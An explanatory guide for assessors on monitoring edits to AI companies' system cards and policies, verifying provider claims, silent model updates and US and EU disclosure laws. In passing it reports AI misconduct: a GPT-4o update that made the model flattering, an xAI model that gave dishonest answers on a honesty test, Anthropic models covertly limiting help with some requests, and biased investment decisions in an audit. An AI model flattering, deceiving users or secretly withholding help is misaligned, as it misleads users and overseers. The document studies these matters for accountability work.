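An assessor who has been monitoring a document can use its history of changes to decide how often to check it. Suppose 52 weekly checks of Norvale's terms of use detected six changes. Dividing 6 by 52 gives about 0.115 changes a week, which is slightly too low because two changes in the same week look like one.

Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina developed a better estimate for search engines, which have to decide how often to revisit each page. In *Crawling the Web*, Cho (2001) assumes that changes follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If a page changes λ times a week on average, the chance of a week without a change is e^(−λ).

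The monitor can estimate that chance from its own log. With n checks and X detected changes, the share of checks that found no change is (n − X)/n, so λ is roughly −ln((n − X)/n). This fails if every check found a change, because the formula then gives infinity. Cho avoids the problem by adding 0.5 to both numbers, which also keeps the average error small:

λ = −ln((n − X + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

For Norvale's terms, λ = −ln(46.5 / 52.5), or about 0.121 changes a week, which is about one change every eight weeks. Six changes are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one change every four weeks to one every five months.

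The correction matters more when a page changes often. If 40 of the 52 checks had found a change, the simple count would give 0.77 changes a week, while Cho's formula would give 1.44. Cho calculates that the monitor has to check about five times as often as the page changes for the simple count to be less than 10% too low. Running the monitor for longer doesn't reduce the error, because it still misses the same share of changes.

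The estimate also gives the chance, 1 − e^(−λt), that a document has changed at least once in the t weeks since a copy was saved. For Norvale's terms, that chance is 11% after one week and 38% after four.

The formula works only for evenly spaced checks. For uneven ones, Cho's method finds the rate of change most likely to have produced the observed pattern. In his example, a program visits a page four times in 20 hours and detects changes after gaps of six and three hours, but none after gaps of four and seven. The best estimate is 2.67 changes in 20 hours, although the program detected only two.

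This version also works with copies from public archives. In *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data*, Jayawardana, Nwala and colleagues (2020) applied it to the Wayback Machine's copies of 19,977 researchers' home pages. They counted a page as updated when it had a new link, and estimated that the typical home page gained links about every 110 days. They warn that the archive saves pages at irregular intervals and so misses some updates.

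### Why launches need more frequent checks

The Poisson assumption fits some pages better than others. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) found that it held for the edit histories of Wikipedia pages. Jayawardana and colleagues found occasional spikes in the updates to researchers' pages, and fewer changes in quick succession than the model predicts. *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019), a survey of the field, objects that the model treats every page as constantly changing, even one whose only change will be its removal.

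Launch documents also violate the assumption because providers make many of their edits in the first few days. One edit also makes another more likely, as when a company corrects a score twice. After these early edits, a system card may stay the same for months.

Suppose Norvale edits its card five times in the two days after launch and once more in the autumn. Weekly checks over the following year would detect two of the six changes, and Cho's formula would give about 0.04 changes a week, or two a year. Even the correct yearly average would poorly predict edits just after launch, since six changes a year would imply only a 3% chance of any edit in those two days.

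The assessor should therefore check most often at the start. A reasonable schedule would be:

- every hour for the first three days
- every six hours until the end of the second week
- every day until the end of the third month
- every week after that.

This schedule takes about 230 checks in the first year, compared with 8,760 for hourly checks all year. Any new edit should restart the hourly checks for a few days. The monitor also needs to check the provider's list of system cards and its news page, so that hourly checks start at launch rather than a day later.

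### Services that already track changes

Three public services monitor AI companies' documents, but none of them is a substitute for an assessor's own monitor.

Watchtower, a dashboard from the nonprofit Midas Project, covers changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. A violation can occur without any change in a policy's wording, and Gallagher, writing in the organisation's own publication, describes such a case from August 2025. xAI's policy ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9% on that measure. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

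No text comparison could have found that conflict, so human analysis is very useful here. But a Watchtower entry may combine a fact about a document with a judgement about whether the company broke a commitment, and the organisation openly campaigns for companies to change what they do. An assessor should read both versions of the policy and judge independently whether the company broke a commitment.

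ConductAtlas covers more companies, with 59 AI platforms listed in its *AI governance observatory*. The observatory lists 17 documents from OpenAI and eight from Anthropic, but only one from Google DeepMind, and monitoring of that one is still pending. Most of the recent changes it shows are to terms of use and privacy policies. The service stores the original file, its hash, the server's headers and the capture time, and refers to a Wayback Machine copy where there is one. It uses Anthropic's Claude models to help rate the severity of changes, including changes to Anthropic's own policies, and acknowledges that these ratings contain errors.

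ConductAtlas restricts access to some of the changes it detects, although it says that all of them are free to browse. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Governance* counts six changes but shows a prompt to unlock three of them, and it hides low-severity changes by default. ConductAtlas' *AI Training Rights Tracker* limits its full collection to subscribers, who pay $19 or $249 a month. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic · Governance*, monitoring of Anthropic began in March 2026, so the service can't show earlier edits.

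Open Terms Archive is the most open of the three. Open Terms Archive lists two collections on generative AI, both of which check for changes every 12 hours:

- **Generative AI Contrib** began in September 2023 as a project of the law school clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. Volunteers now maintain it. It covers 141 documents from 48 services.
- **GenAI Governance Archive** covers 56 documents from 11 large providers. A research group at the University of Bremen has run it since November 2025.

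Anyone can download the original captures, the cleaned versions and the rules that produced them, and check whether a reported change came from the provider or from a faulty rule. The collections concentrate on terms and policies, and some versions may be missing. The server for Generative AI Contrib moved from London to Dublin in December 2025, so a difference between the last London copy and the first Dublin copy could reflect separate terms for the UK and the EU rather than an edit.

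| Service | Main coverage | Method | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | Safety policies of large AI companies | People analyse changes and alleged violations | Public analyses | Mixes findings with advocacy |
| ConductAtlas | Terms and privacy policies of 59 AI platforms | Daily captures, hashes and text comparison | Partly free, partly paid | False alarms and a short history |
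| Open Terms Archive | Terms and policies of generative AI services | Captures every 12 hours, with published cleaning rules | Free downloads | Few or no system cards |

Assessors can't rely on any of the three for the full text of system cards, which contain most of the evidence about tests. They can monitor system cards with a tool such as webchanges, which fetches a page or PDF, extracts the relevant text, compares it with the previous copy and sends a report. Anyone can also run Open Terms Archive's software for free.

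### What an edit does to a claim

When a source changes, the assessor has to decide whether the claim still stands, which depends partly on how they worded it. No later edit can falsify a dated claim such as "On 5 March 2026, Norvale reported 980 refusals in 1,000 requests", but "Norvale reports 980 refusals" becomes false as soon as the company changes the number.

| Source passage | What happens to the claim | What to show readers |
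|---|---|---|
| Intact | It stands, unless a change elsewhere in the document calls for a new review | The date of the latest check |
| Moved | It stands once someone has read the passage in its new place | The old and new locations |
| Reworded with the same meaning | It stands as a dated statement once a second reader agrees that the meaning is the same | Both wordings, with dates |
| Materially changed | A dated statement stands. Any other claim needs a new review, and a correction if it is now wrong | Both wordings with the differences marked, and any change to a grade |
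| Gone | A dated statement stands if the archived copy is sound. "Norvale reports" has to become "Norvale reported" | The old wording, the archived copy, and the dates of the last copy with the passage and the first without it |

An unedited passage can still be out of date because of something the provider has since said elsewhere. In June 2026, Willison (2026) described an objection to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which said the models would limit their help with some requests about developing advanced language models and would not tell the user. After an outcry, Anthropic announced on social media that it would make this safeguard visible and send such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A quotation from the original card would still accurately show what Anthropic had published, but it would soon have been wrong as a description of the product, whether or not Anthropic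 edited the card.

A material change takes the most thought. Suppose that, after adding the note about evasive answers, Norvale changes 980 refusals to 940. If the company explains that it had wrongly counted 40 evasive answers as refusals, the assessor has to correct the guide's figure from 98% to 94%. Otherwise the guide should follow the usual rule for conflicting versions and quote both figures with their dates. If Norvale tested a newer snapshot, the guide should also give the snapshot for each figure.

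A correction notice should make clear that the guide copied the card accurately and that the error was Norvale's. If the assessor had misread the card, the notice should make that clear instead. Readers need to know which error occurred, because only a misreading is a reason to trust the assessor less.

The assessor also has to find every score and grade that depends on the claim. If the guide gives an A to models that refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, the new figure lowers Norvale 3 to a B. The notice could read:

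> **Correction, 24 April 2026.** Norvale's system card listed 980 refusals in 1,000 requests when we saved it on 5 March. Between 20 and 21 April, Norvale changed the figure to 940. The company told us it had counted 40 evasive answers as refusals by mistake. We have changed our figure from 98% to 94% and our grade from A to B.

The notice should link to both archived copies and appear next to the claim, not only on a separate corrections page. Replacing the old figure without a notice would itself be an undisclosed edit to the guide.

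### Asking the provider

Before publishing criticism of an edit, the assessor should send the provider both passages with their capture times and ask whether it made the change, why, and which model or period each wording describes. A deadline of a few working days is fair. If the provider does not reply, the assessor can say so and publish the comparison.

A provider's answer is evidence, but it doesn't always settle the matter. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, that scored much higher on a reasoning test. Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the launch, Google released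 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. The suspicion is reasonable, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it. Because the Midas Project had published Google's replies, readers could compare them with what happened next.

Comparing two copies proves only that the text differed at two times. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that several voluntary commitments from 2023 were missing from Anthropic's transparency hub. They included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Commitments on AI-generated sexual images remained. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025)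 also reported the deletion, but added that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said the company still intended to honour its commitments. By July 2026, Anthropic had a page about how it was meeting them, arranged by subject because they overlapped.

The saved copies supported the claim that Anthropic had removed the text, but showing that it had abandoned the promises would have required evidence about what the company did. The word "quietly" also implies that the provider didn't announce the change, so the assessor has to search the changelog, any redline and the company's announcements before using it. If that search finds nothing, the assessor could safely write, "Norvale removed this promise from its policy between 20 and 21 April, and we found no notice of the change."

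## What an accurate quotation leaves unverified about the model

A buyer's guide can quote Norvale's system card correctly and still mislead readers about the model. Norvale may lack good evidence for what it wrote, and the model it tested may not be the one its customers now use.

### From the provider's statement to the evidence

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance* (2026), graded the evidence behind 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, about 42% were in between, and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

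These rates don't carry over directly to the system cards of large AI companies, because Hugging Face hosts cards from all kinds of publishers and HELM's reports come from outside evaluators. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the well-supported share, about the width expected if all 412 claims were independent. Claims from the same card probably have similar faults, so the real uncertainty is larger.

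In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury examined 61 claims from the public disclosures of 12 model creators and found that an outsider could verify 21% of them using only the information released with them. Because the sample is small, the true share for similar documents could be from about 13% to 33%. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and a lack of access to what an outsider would need to judge it.

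A claim that nobody outside the provider can verify may still be true. To check the 980 refusals, a reader would need Norvale's 1,000 requests, the model's answers and the scoring rules. Norvale has a good reason to keep the requests private, because developers can easily train a model to pass a published test. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* suggests that in such cases the provider should withhold the prompts but publish the categories of threat, the method, the scoring rules and the evaluators' qualifications, and explain who may review the withheld material.

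Secrecy explains only some of the gaps. The same article summarises a June 2026 analysis of more than 101,000 published benchmark results, in which 96.5% of the records lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9% of them, although publishing it would rarely reveal anything valuable.

### Results the provider leaves out

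A provider can mislead with true statements by choosing which results to publish. Suppose Norvale 3 refuses 97% of harmful requests, and Norvale runs its test ten times, with 1,000 newly drawn requests each time. Any one run has about a 3% chance of producing 980 or more refusals, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 28%. If one did, Norvale could publish that run alone, and its sentence about 980 refusals would be true.

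Selection can also make a model look more dangerous. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that, for some dangerous-capability scores, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports the highest result across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This makes sense in a safety test, where the company wants to know the worst case, but the score may not describe the released model.

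An assessor can't count unpublished runs, but can ask the provider how many there were and whether it decided in advance which one to report. The assessor can also look for omissions by comparing the card with the previous model's card. If Norvale reported on election misuse for Norvale 2 but not for Norvale 3, it may have dropped the test, moved the result to another document or left out a result it disliked. The assessor should ask Norvale why before writing anything about the omission.

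### What evaluators with inside access can add

Some outside organisations, such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, see evidence that readers of a system card can't. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials (METR, 2026). METR specified that it had reviewed the version of 11 February 2026. Its review covered Anthropic's argument and the redactions for the public version.

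An outside review can show that a provider's conclusion rests on weak evidence. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions, and judged that the cited results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

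Evaluators can't share everything they see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

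The terms of access affect how much an evaluator can publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have access similar to employees', and the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

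A short statement about redactions makes outside reviews easier to use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still depend on METR's judgement, but they know that it considered whether the redactions mattered. An assessor who cites an outside review should record what the evaluator saw, who could redact the report and whether the evaluator thought the redactions mattered.

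### From the model described to the model served

Even a well-supported result describes only the model that the provider tested. Simula reports that Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user in June 2026, after a US export-control order. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with the same weights but a new safety filter. Any result that depended on the old filter then had to be tested again.

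Anthropic disclosed that change. Abraham and Bucknall studied silent updates, which they define as changes that materially affect how a system behaves for users and are made without public disclosure. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures what an outsider can find out about such changes at nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

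The researchers settled the 29 questions before anyone scored a provider. A single rater then answered them from public documents and ordinary API access. The evidence fills more than 270 rows, each with an address, an access date and a verbatim passage. The rater used archived copies from twelve, six, three and one month before the scoring date where a current page was insufficient or had changed.

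A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the providers separately, so there is no measure of agreement between raters. Whenever all nine providers scored zero on a question, the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes safety test figures | 7 |
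| Documents identifiers that stay fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match an API response to the evaluation that describes it | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular model versions | 0 |

Total scores averaged 16.4 out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. They measure what outsiders can see, not how carefully a company works. For example, the rater couldn't check some of Meta's API directly because it was in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study.

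Eight of the nine providers keep a changelog, but most use it for launches and prices. Only three or four describe changes in the behaviour of existing models; the paper gives both numbers.

Only Anthropic names the exact snapshot, stating in the Opus 4.7 card that it tested the final released version. A customer still can't confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters behind an API response match the ones in the card, because the model name in the response is only the provider's own statement.

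In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gives detailed safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers can use dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card which snapshot the scores are for. An assessor can therefore quote a score exactly and still not know which identifier to test. Chatbot users know even less. Seven of the nine providers offer both an API and a chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

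The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. By default, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI says it runs gpt-oss-120b with less precise numbers to save computing power, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same model. A guide based on tests of Norvale 3 through another company's service should therefore name that service.

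Replicate, a company that hosts models, shows that commercial providers can do better by offering fixed versions with permanent identifiers. It identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who recorded the hash can request the same version later. The customer sees only the hash that Replicate reports and has to trust the company to run the matching files, so Abraham and Bucknall go slightly too far when they write that the evaluator can verify that the two versions are identical bit for bit.

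Contracts may discourage outsiders from running their own tests. Abraham and Bucknall count six providers that restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere prohibits it explicitly. The other five ban the use of their services to build or support competing products, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking. A buyer's guide doesn't compete with an AI model, so the count probably overstates the obstacle for most assessors. But in July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

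### Bound claims and backend fingerprints

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives a precise condition for when a claim about a hosted model still refers to a definite system. A model's name is an identifier, *i*. When someone uses it, the service directs the request to a configuration, *r*(*i*), which includes the weights, system prompt, filters, settings, hardware and software. The claim also has a context, *C*, such as a period, a region or a group of users.

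The claim is bound if the name leads to the same configuration every time anyone uses it within that context. In the paper's notation, this requires stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥, where ⊥ means that the name leads to no configuration, for instance because the provider has retired the model.

Suppose Norvale's alias "norvale-3" pointed to the February snapshot throughout March, with nothing else changing, and Norvale moved the alias to another snapshot in April. A claim about norvale-3 is then bound to one fixed model during March, but unbound over the period from March to June. The claim may still be true of the February snapshot, but a reader who types "norvale-3" in June will test a different one.

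Ristea and Mavroudis then tested whether dated identifiers solve the problem. OpenAI's older API returns a code called a system fingerprint with each response, which the company says identifies the backend configuration. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They used one account and sent the same prompt with the same settings every time.

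| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

Requests to each of the dated model names returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints in two months, although researchers treat these names as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint field can't serve as a stable reference for a claim.

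A fingerprint can change without the model's behaviour changing. A popular model runs on many machines at once, and two of them could run the same weights with different hardware or software. They might then have different fingerprints but give the same answer to almost every request. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and now marks it as deprecated.

Facchini notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year. The dozens of fingerprints seen in two months therefore probably reflect much smaller differences, such as which machine answered. Ristea and Mavroudis counted the codes but did not compare the answers, so their results don't show that OpenAI served 163 versions of one model.

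The gpt-4o alias shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, the one OpenAI says it points to, and none with the other two gpt-4o snapshots. Fingerprints could therefore help someone notice that an alias had moved to a different snapshot, but they can't show that a snapshot has stayed the same.

A model's behaviour sometimes changes sharply while its name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering and agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so anyone who had evaluated it a week earlier couldn't tell from the name whether their results still applied.

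### Attestation and behavioural fingerprinting

Cryptographic attestation could let customers check which model answered them. The provider would run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to stop even its operator from secretly altering the program. The hardware would produce a signed report of the weights and settings, and each answer would carry a signature linked to that report. Any change to the weights or settings would change the report.

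If Norvale printed the attestation report for its February snapshot in the system card, customers could compare it with the report for their own answers. That would provide the link that Abraham and Bucknall found at none of the nine providers. But attestation needs the provider's cooperation and a lot of engineering, and it offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation system.

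Behavioural fingerprinting lets an outsider check a model without the provider's cooperation. The outsider sends the model a set of questions, stores the pattern of answers, and repeats the questions later. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a tool called LLMmap, which could distinguish 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy using eight questions. Detecting a small change within one model is much harder.

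Suppose the assessor sends 200 randomly chosen harmful requests to Norvale 3 in March and another 200 in June. If the refusal rate has fallen from 98% to 91%, a standard significance test has about an 87% chance of detecting the change. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 97%, the assessor would need about 3,800 requests on each date. This method is therefore practical for detecting large changes, but confirming that nothing has changed takes many more requests.

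A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and keep the model's answers to them the same. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the questions so that others can repeat the check, while keeping the rest secret and replacing them over time. If only the answers to the secret questions changed, the provider might have adapted its model to the public ones.

### An audit repeated a year later

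Facchini tested whether an audit result still holds after a year. In a simulated investment task, language models read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed in the founder's name, which suggested gender and origin, and in the founder's university. Each run consisted of 5,400 requests, 25 for each of 216 combinations. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with models from four providers in the first round and five in the later two.

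Only one of the four models from 2025, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same identifier and by the same route a year later. The prompts were identical byte for byte. On average, the model gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026, a drop of about a quarter in the difference. Facchini measured eight other effects, including those of gender and origin. Taken together, the nine effects had changed significantly (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant under the strictest test, which allowed for the small number of founder names.

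The direction of the bias was more consistent than its size. Elite founders had an advantage in all 16 runs of this pitch across the three dates, including the runs with newer models. But the same bias can appear differently in a newer model. The older DeepSeek model's funding rate was 7 percentage points higher for elite founders than for the others, and it gave the elite founders it funded €30,435 more. Its successor had a gap of 33 points in the funding rate but only €9,403 in the amount. An assessor who checked only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

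The study can't establish why gpt-4.1 changed. OpenAI may have altered how it served the model or replaced the model behind the identifier, and the 2025 responses don't show which model produced them. Facchini repeated the audit only once after five weeks, which is too little to measure normal variation between runs. The study also covers a single task, and Facchini developed the theory behind it after seeing the results of the first two rounds.

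Facchini also coded 43 passages from the documents and contracts of the five providers and Together AI to see what they promise about such changes. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. Anthropic made the firmest promise about fixed versions in its documentation, but excluded infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Google now sends requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, but a customer who looks only at the model's responses would miss the announcement.

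The stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. Facchini could compare the stated period with the actual notice in two cases, and in both the provider gave less than it had stated:

- Mistral's policy states six months. It announced the retirement of mistral-large-2411 on 27 February 2026 and retired the model on 31 May, about three months later.
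- OpenAI's policy also states six months. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice.

OpenAI's policy allows a shorter notice period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The documents therefore support the claim that OpenAI gave three months' notice although its policy states six, but they don't quite prove that it broke the policy. Large customers may have private contracts with stronger guarantees. Facchini coded all the passages alone, with help from a language model, so there is no measure of agreement between coders here either.

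### Wording a claim so that it stays true

Researchers often leave out the details that would tie a result to a particular model. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies that appeared in the year to 17 July 2026. Only seven gave a dated or similarly precise model identifier. The newest model in each study was typically 281 days old when the study appeared, and 35 studies included at least one model family that already had a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety rather than at random, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is in general.

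An old result can remain correct if it is worded as a past test of a specific model. Iacono contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" with "Large language models achieve 68%". The second wording is a claim about a changing group of models, so the next release could make it false.

A claim based on a provider document needs four details: the model identifier, the document version, the date of the test and who measured the result. If Norvale's card identifies the February snapshot as norvale-3-2026-02-10, the buyer's guide could write:

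> In the 2 March 2026 version of its system card, Norvale reported that norvale-3-2026-02-10 refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests in a single-message test that the company ran in February 2026.

Each detail prevents a different mistake:

| If the guide leaves out | A reader could wrongly conclude that |
|---|---|
| The model identifier | The result applies to whatever the alias "norvale-3" points to now |
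| The document version | The guide misquoted Norvale, because the current card has different words |
| The date of the test | Norvale ran the test recently, or on the day it published the card |
| Who measured the result | The guide's authors or an independent laboratory ran the test |

The assessor shouldn't guess a missing detail. For GPT-5, an accurate claim would attribute the score to "gpt-5-thinking, for which OpenAI's card gives no dated snapshot". *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* recommends recording the gap and warning readers that later tests may give different results. It also recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new review, such as a new snapshot, a changed system prompt or a serious incident.

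Iacono points out that one new release can overturn a ranking of models, while a finding about how much people trust the models may hold for longer. A claim in the guide such as "the safest model for schools" therefore needs rechecking sooner than a statement about how teachers use chatbots.

To describe the current product in the guide, the assessor needs to test it. If Norvale shared its 1,000 requests, the assessor could send them to the alias and write, "On 1 June 2026, we sent Norvale's 1,000 requests to norvale-3 through the company's API, and it refused 910." If there is room for only a few words, "Norvale reported 98% refusals for its February snapshot" is still much safer than "Norvale 3 refuses 98% of harmful requests".

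## Legal duties and publishing practices that keep versions checkable

Citing the exact version of a document helps only if readers can still get that version. New laws in the United States and Europe require AI providers to publish or keep safety documents, but none gives the public a right to see earlier versions.

### Three state laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

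Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification". The developer doesn't have to mark what changed or keep the old version online. If this rule had applied when OpenAI narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models, OpenAI could have called the change immaterial or published a general justification without mentioning the change.

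Developers must also publish a transparency report when they launch a new or "substantially modified" model. A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The 30-day rule applies only to the framework, so it doesn't require a company to disclose an edit made to its system card the day after launch. The company also decides, in its own framework, how much a model has to change before it needs a new report.

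The rule on false statements covers more kinds of document, including launch posts as well as system cards. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about whether it follows its framework. Most benchmark results have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the rule probably doesn't cover the hallucination rates and mathematics scores in the Astra post. It might cover the hacking scores, because the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The rule doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

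Developers may redact what they need to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but readers have no right to see it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same rules as California's law on changed frameworks, misleading statements and redactions. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

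In New York, a new state office can also add publication requirements. One example in the Act is having providers send their frameworks to the office. If the office required this for every version and kept them all, it would have official copies that providers couldn't change. The Act exempts reports of safety incidents and internal-use risks from public-records requests, but not frameworks, so outsiders might be able to request old versions.

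The governor of Illinois signed the state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that the law goes significantly further than the other two because large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires both the framework and the audits from 2028. Its rules on changes, false statements and redactions match California's.

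The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents and has to report whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, including the 30-day rule. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It has to keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. However, the developer can forbid the auditor to copy or remove material, so the auditor may have no independent record of what the documents contained.

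### The European code

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, requires companies that sign the Code to update the documentation when relevant facts change and to keep previous versions until ten years after the model's launch. Because the ten years run from the launch, a provider that replaces a version nine years in has to keep the old one for only one more year.

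These files are mostly not for the public. The EU's AI Office can request information from them, for itself or for national authorities. Companies that build products on the model can get the parts meant for them, normally within 14 days. In both cases, the Code calls for the most up-to-date information. It doesn't specify who may see the old versions, but it describes the stored information as evidence of compliance, and the AI Office can ask for anything else it needs for its work.

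Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" whether to publish any of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes publication as "recommended", which is a little stronger than the text of the chapter, so an assessor should quote the chapter itself.

The European Commission says the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. In that chapter, signatories promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

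| | California and New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change | New framework and justification within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | Updated summaries, in some cases |
| What the provider must keep | Unredacted information, for five years | The same, plus the full audit reports | Old model documentation, until ten years after the model's launch |
| Who can see old versions | No public right of access | No public right of access, though the auditor sees unredacted documents | Probably the AI Office, if it needs them |
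| Launch posts and benchmark tables | Only false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | The same | Not part of the required documentation |
| Redactions | For secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons, with an explanation | The same | Most documentation is confidential, and public summaries can omit sensitive details |

### A separate document for the law

The state laws require a company to follow the framework it publishes, but the company writes that framework itself. It can therefore publish a short framework to comply with the laws and keep its detailed promises in other documents.

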